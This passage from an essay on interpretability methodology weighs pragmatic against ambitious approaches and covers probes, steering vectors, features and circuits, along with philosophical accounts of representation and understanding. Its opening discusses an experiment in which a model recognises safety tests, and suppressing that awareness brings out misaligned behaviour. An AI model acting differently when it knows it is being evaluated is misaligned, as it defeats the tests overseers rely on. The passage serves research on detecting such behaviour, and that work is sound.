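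The post concludes that the new approach is not mechanistic interpretability. It would count under the community meaning of the term, because the same group of researchers is doing the work.

The Sonnet case also shows why the kind of evidence still matters to a pragmatist. The experiment is an intervention, but the safety question is a counterfactual one about what the model would have done if it had not recognised the test. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the vector might have contained concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it *caused* some of the bad behaviour, but doubts that this happened. One could check by subtracting the vector on prompts that the model doesn't take for tests. If the vector affects only the model's awareness of being tested, its behaviour on those prompts should change little.

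Joshi and colleagues make this objection in general terms. They argue that success on a proxy task tells us about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail elsewhere. They mention that probes built on sparse autoencoders fail when the data changes. The DeepMind team cites similar results in favour of its own approach. It had expected these probes to generalise better than ordinary ones. It learned that they mostly didn't by testing them on practical tasks instead of measuring how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations.

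Both are right about this case. The tests revealed the failure, but predicting the next one would require an account of what the probes had learned.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking only for himself. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and together they can be misleading. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, so he wants to know why a safety method works and which changes would break it.

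He argues that ambitious research does have a way to measure progress. For example, researchers can replace activations with values predicted from their explanations and see whether the model gets worse. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker measures for now.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares the indirect-object circuit with OpenAI's later work on models whose weights are mostly zero. The older circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a slightly stricter test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over general text rather than over text from the task.

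Gao recognises that the comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI trained the new models to be interpretable, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing one. Randomly chosen neurons in the new models are also much harder to understand than the neurons in the published circuits. The results show that simple circuits can exist, but not that GPT-2 contains equally simple ones that Wang and colleagues missed.

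A commenter on Gao's post argues that full understanding is unattainable because a model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Looking up only what a question requires would not solve the problem, because one would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. A more modest aim would be to answer questions more reliably than pragmatic methods can, without anything close to a proof. The commenter has become less optimistic about that too, because complications such as attention heads that take over for missing ones make it hard in practice. The commenter also sees no reason to call this aim ambitious.

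Critics worry that the pragmatic approach will discourage research that seeks understanding without a known use. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability takes resources that competing methods don't need, so only work that outperforms those methods will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. A comment on the DeepMind post adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be useful. The DeepMind team replies that this objection may be correct and that part of the field should keep doing open-ended research, but it thinks too many researchers already prefer such work.

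According to *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the two sides cannot resolve their disagreement because the field has never agreed on what would count as success. That is true of the field as a whole, but researchers on a single project can still state their goal. Anthropic's researchers could make the Sonnet tests more useful without knowing how the model recognises a test, but they would have needed much more to claim that they had explained how it does so.

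### Does a mechanism replace talk of beliefs and understanding?

Chalmers proposes that researchers interpret AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that something is true, wanting it to be true or considering it probable. He wants to use a network's mechanism to find out about these attitudes. One might instead think that researchers could stop discussing them once they had recovered everything the network computes, because the mechanism would explain its behaviour without such terms.

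He argues that finding a model's concepts is not enough. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the whole proposition, we still wouldn't know the model's attitude towards it, and a model that believes a war has begun is very different from one that has war as a goal.

Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, a system that would list another system's most relevant attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A more detailed log could also include the mechanism behind each attitude.

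Existing methods can provide some of the evidence that an internal state represents something. Philosophical theories of representation often appeal to *information*, meaning what the state correlates with, or *use*, meaning what it causes. Probes provide evidence about information, and interventions about use.

In 2023, researchers studied a network that they had trained to play the board game Othello. Probes could read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers changed the activation pattern for a black piece on square e4 to the pattern for a white one, the network chose moves better suited to the altered board.

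Interventions alone gave a less convincing result in the 2022 work on editing language models. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it generated advice to fly there to see the tower. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method does not seem to reveal a robust representation of the fact.

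Craver's warning about vague verbs applies to "represent". Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, the internal state that has effects, from its *content*, what the state stands for. In the Othello network, the vehicle is a pattern of activations, and the content is that there is a white piece on e4. The content helps explain why the pattern's effects on later layers lead to sensible moves, but it does not explain how the pattern produces those effects, so it cannot fill a gap in the mechanism.

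The everyday terms may need to change. Chalmers mentions Patricia and Paul Churchland, philosophers who regard belief and desire as crude concepts, and he expects researchers to develop more precise ones. He also allows *generalised* attitudes that do not require a mind, so even a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. This avoids a dispute about whether AI systems have minds, but attributing a goal to a language model then implies less than attributing one to a person.

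Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use interpretability findings to argue that language models can understand things. They take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and they distinguish three kinds:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of the same thing. Their evidence is features.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
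- *Principled understanding* replaces many memorised facts with a rule that unifies them. Their evidence is circuits.

For conceptual understanding, they discuss a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge.

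The range of inputs is good evidence that the feature unifies different descriptions of the bridge. The intervention is weaker evidence of how the model normally uses the feature, because it sets the feature to a level never reached on ordinary text. The intervention would fail Craver and colleagues' matching condition. A smaller change that made the model confuse two bridges would be more informative.

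The modular addition network is a natural example of principled understanding, since it stopped relying on memorised answers and computed them all with one procedure. Beckmann and Queloz do not think such mechanisms replace cruder ones. Language models also reproduce memorised text and use shallow rules of thumb, sometimes alongside more general methods, and this mixture makes them unlike people. Finding a circuit for one task is therefore little evidence that the model understands another.

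Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness could accept all these findings and still deny that the network understands addition. But Chalmers, like Beckmann and Queloz, treats the mechanism as evidence for or against using mental terms. None of them uses "mechanistic" to mean free of such terms.

### Three proposals for the word

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a narrow definition of "mechanistic interpretability", which requires explanations to trace causes through things that exist in the network. They also suggest a way to check such explanations. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts match the model's at each layer, whereas behavioural faithfulness only requires the outputs to match. Checking the activations could distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm even when both give the same sums. A probe,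 a steering vector or a single feature would not qualify as a mechanistic explanation on its own, because it does not predict the steps from input to output.

*EIS II*, a post in a series on interpretability, argues that a term restricted to mechanisms would be fairly arbitrary, because any insight that helps people do what they want with a model is worth having. This is a good argument against funding only mechanistic research, but it does not show that a precise word for such research would be useless.

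Another proposal is to drop the name. The DeepMind team comes close to this when it says it does not particularly care about the name. Chalmers's vocabulary could partly replace the old term. In his vocabulary, *behavioural* interpretability studies inputs and outputs, *algorithmic* interpretability studies procedures, and *representational* interpretability studies what internal states stand for. These terms would tell readers more than "mechanistic" does. But Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers also use "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" in different ways, so renaming the field would leave much of the confusion.

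The remaining option is to keep the loose label and state the evidence each time. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the quantity they want to know, the interventions it concerns and the explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence. They illustrate the last requirement with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them will not show which one it is, so researchers who have run only those tests should not claim to know.

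For the five results in the table, such statements might read:

- *Probe:* A linear classifier predicts refusal from this layer on these prompts. We did not change the layer.
- *Steering vector:* Adding this vector makes the model refuse more often on these prompts. We do not know whether the model uses this direction by itself.
- *Feature:* This feature is active on text about bridges. An autoencoder of another size might divide it differently.
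- *Indirect-object circuit:* With all other heads replaced by averages, these 26 heads reproduce 87% of GPT-2 small's preference on sentences from 15 templates. Another circuit might do as well.
- *Modular addition:* This one-layer network adds by combining angles at five frequencies. Networks with a different architecture may use another method.

This is the most practical of the three proposals, because a researcher can adopt it without waiting for the field to agree on a definition. It depends on authors keeping the qualifications in their titles and abstracts, where they are easiest to leave out. The narrow definition is still useful for deciding whether something is a mechanistic explanation in the philosophical sense, because listing the evidence does not establish how much is enough.

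Researchers can also state their evidence when they use mental terms. When they write that a model "knows" where the Eiffel Tower is, they could add whether a probe found the information, whether editing it changed the model's answers, and whether the change held when they asked the question the other way round.
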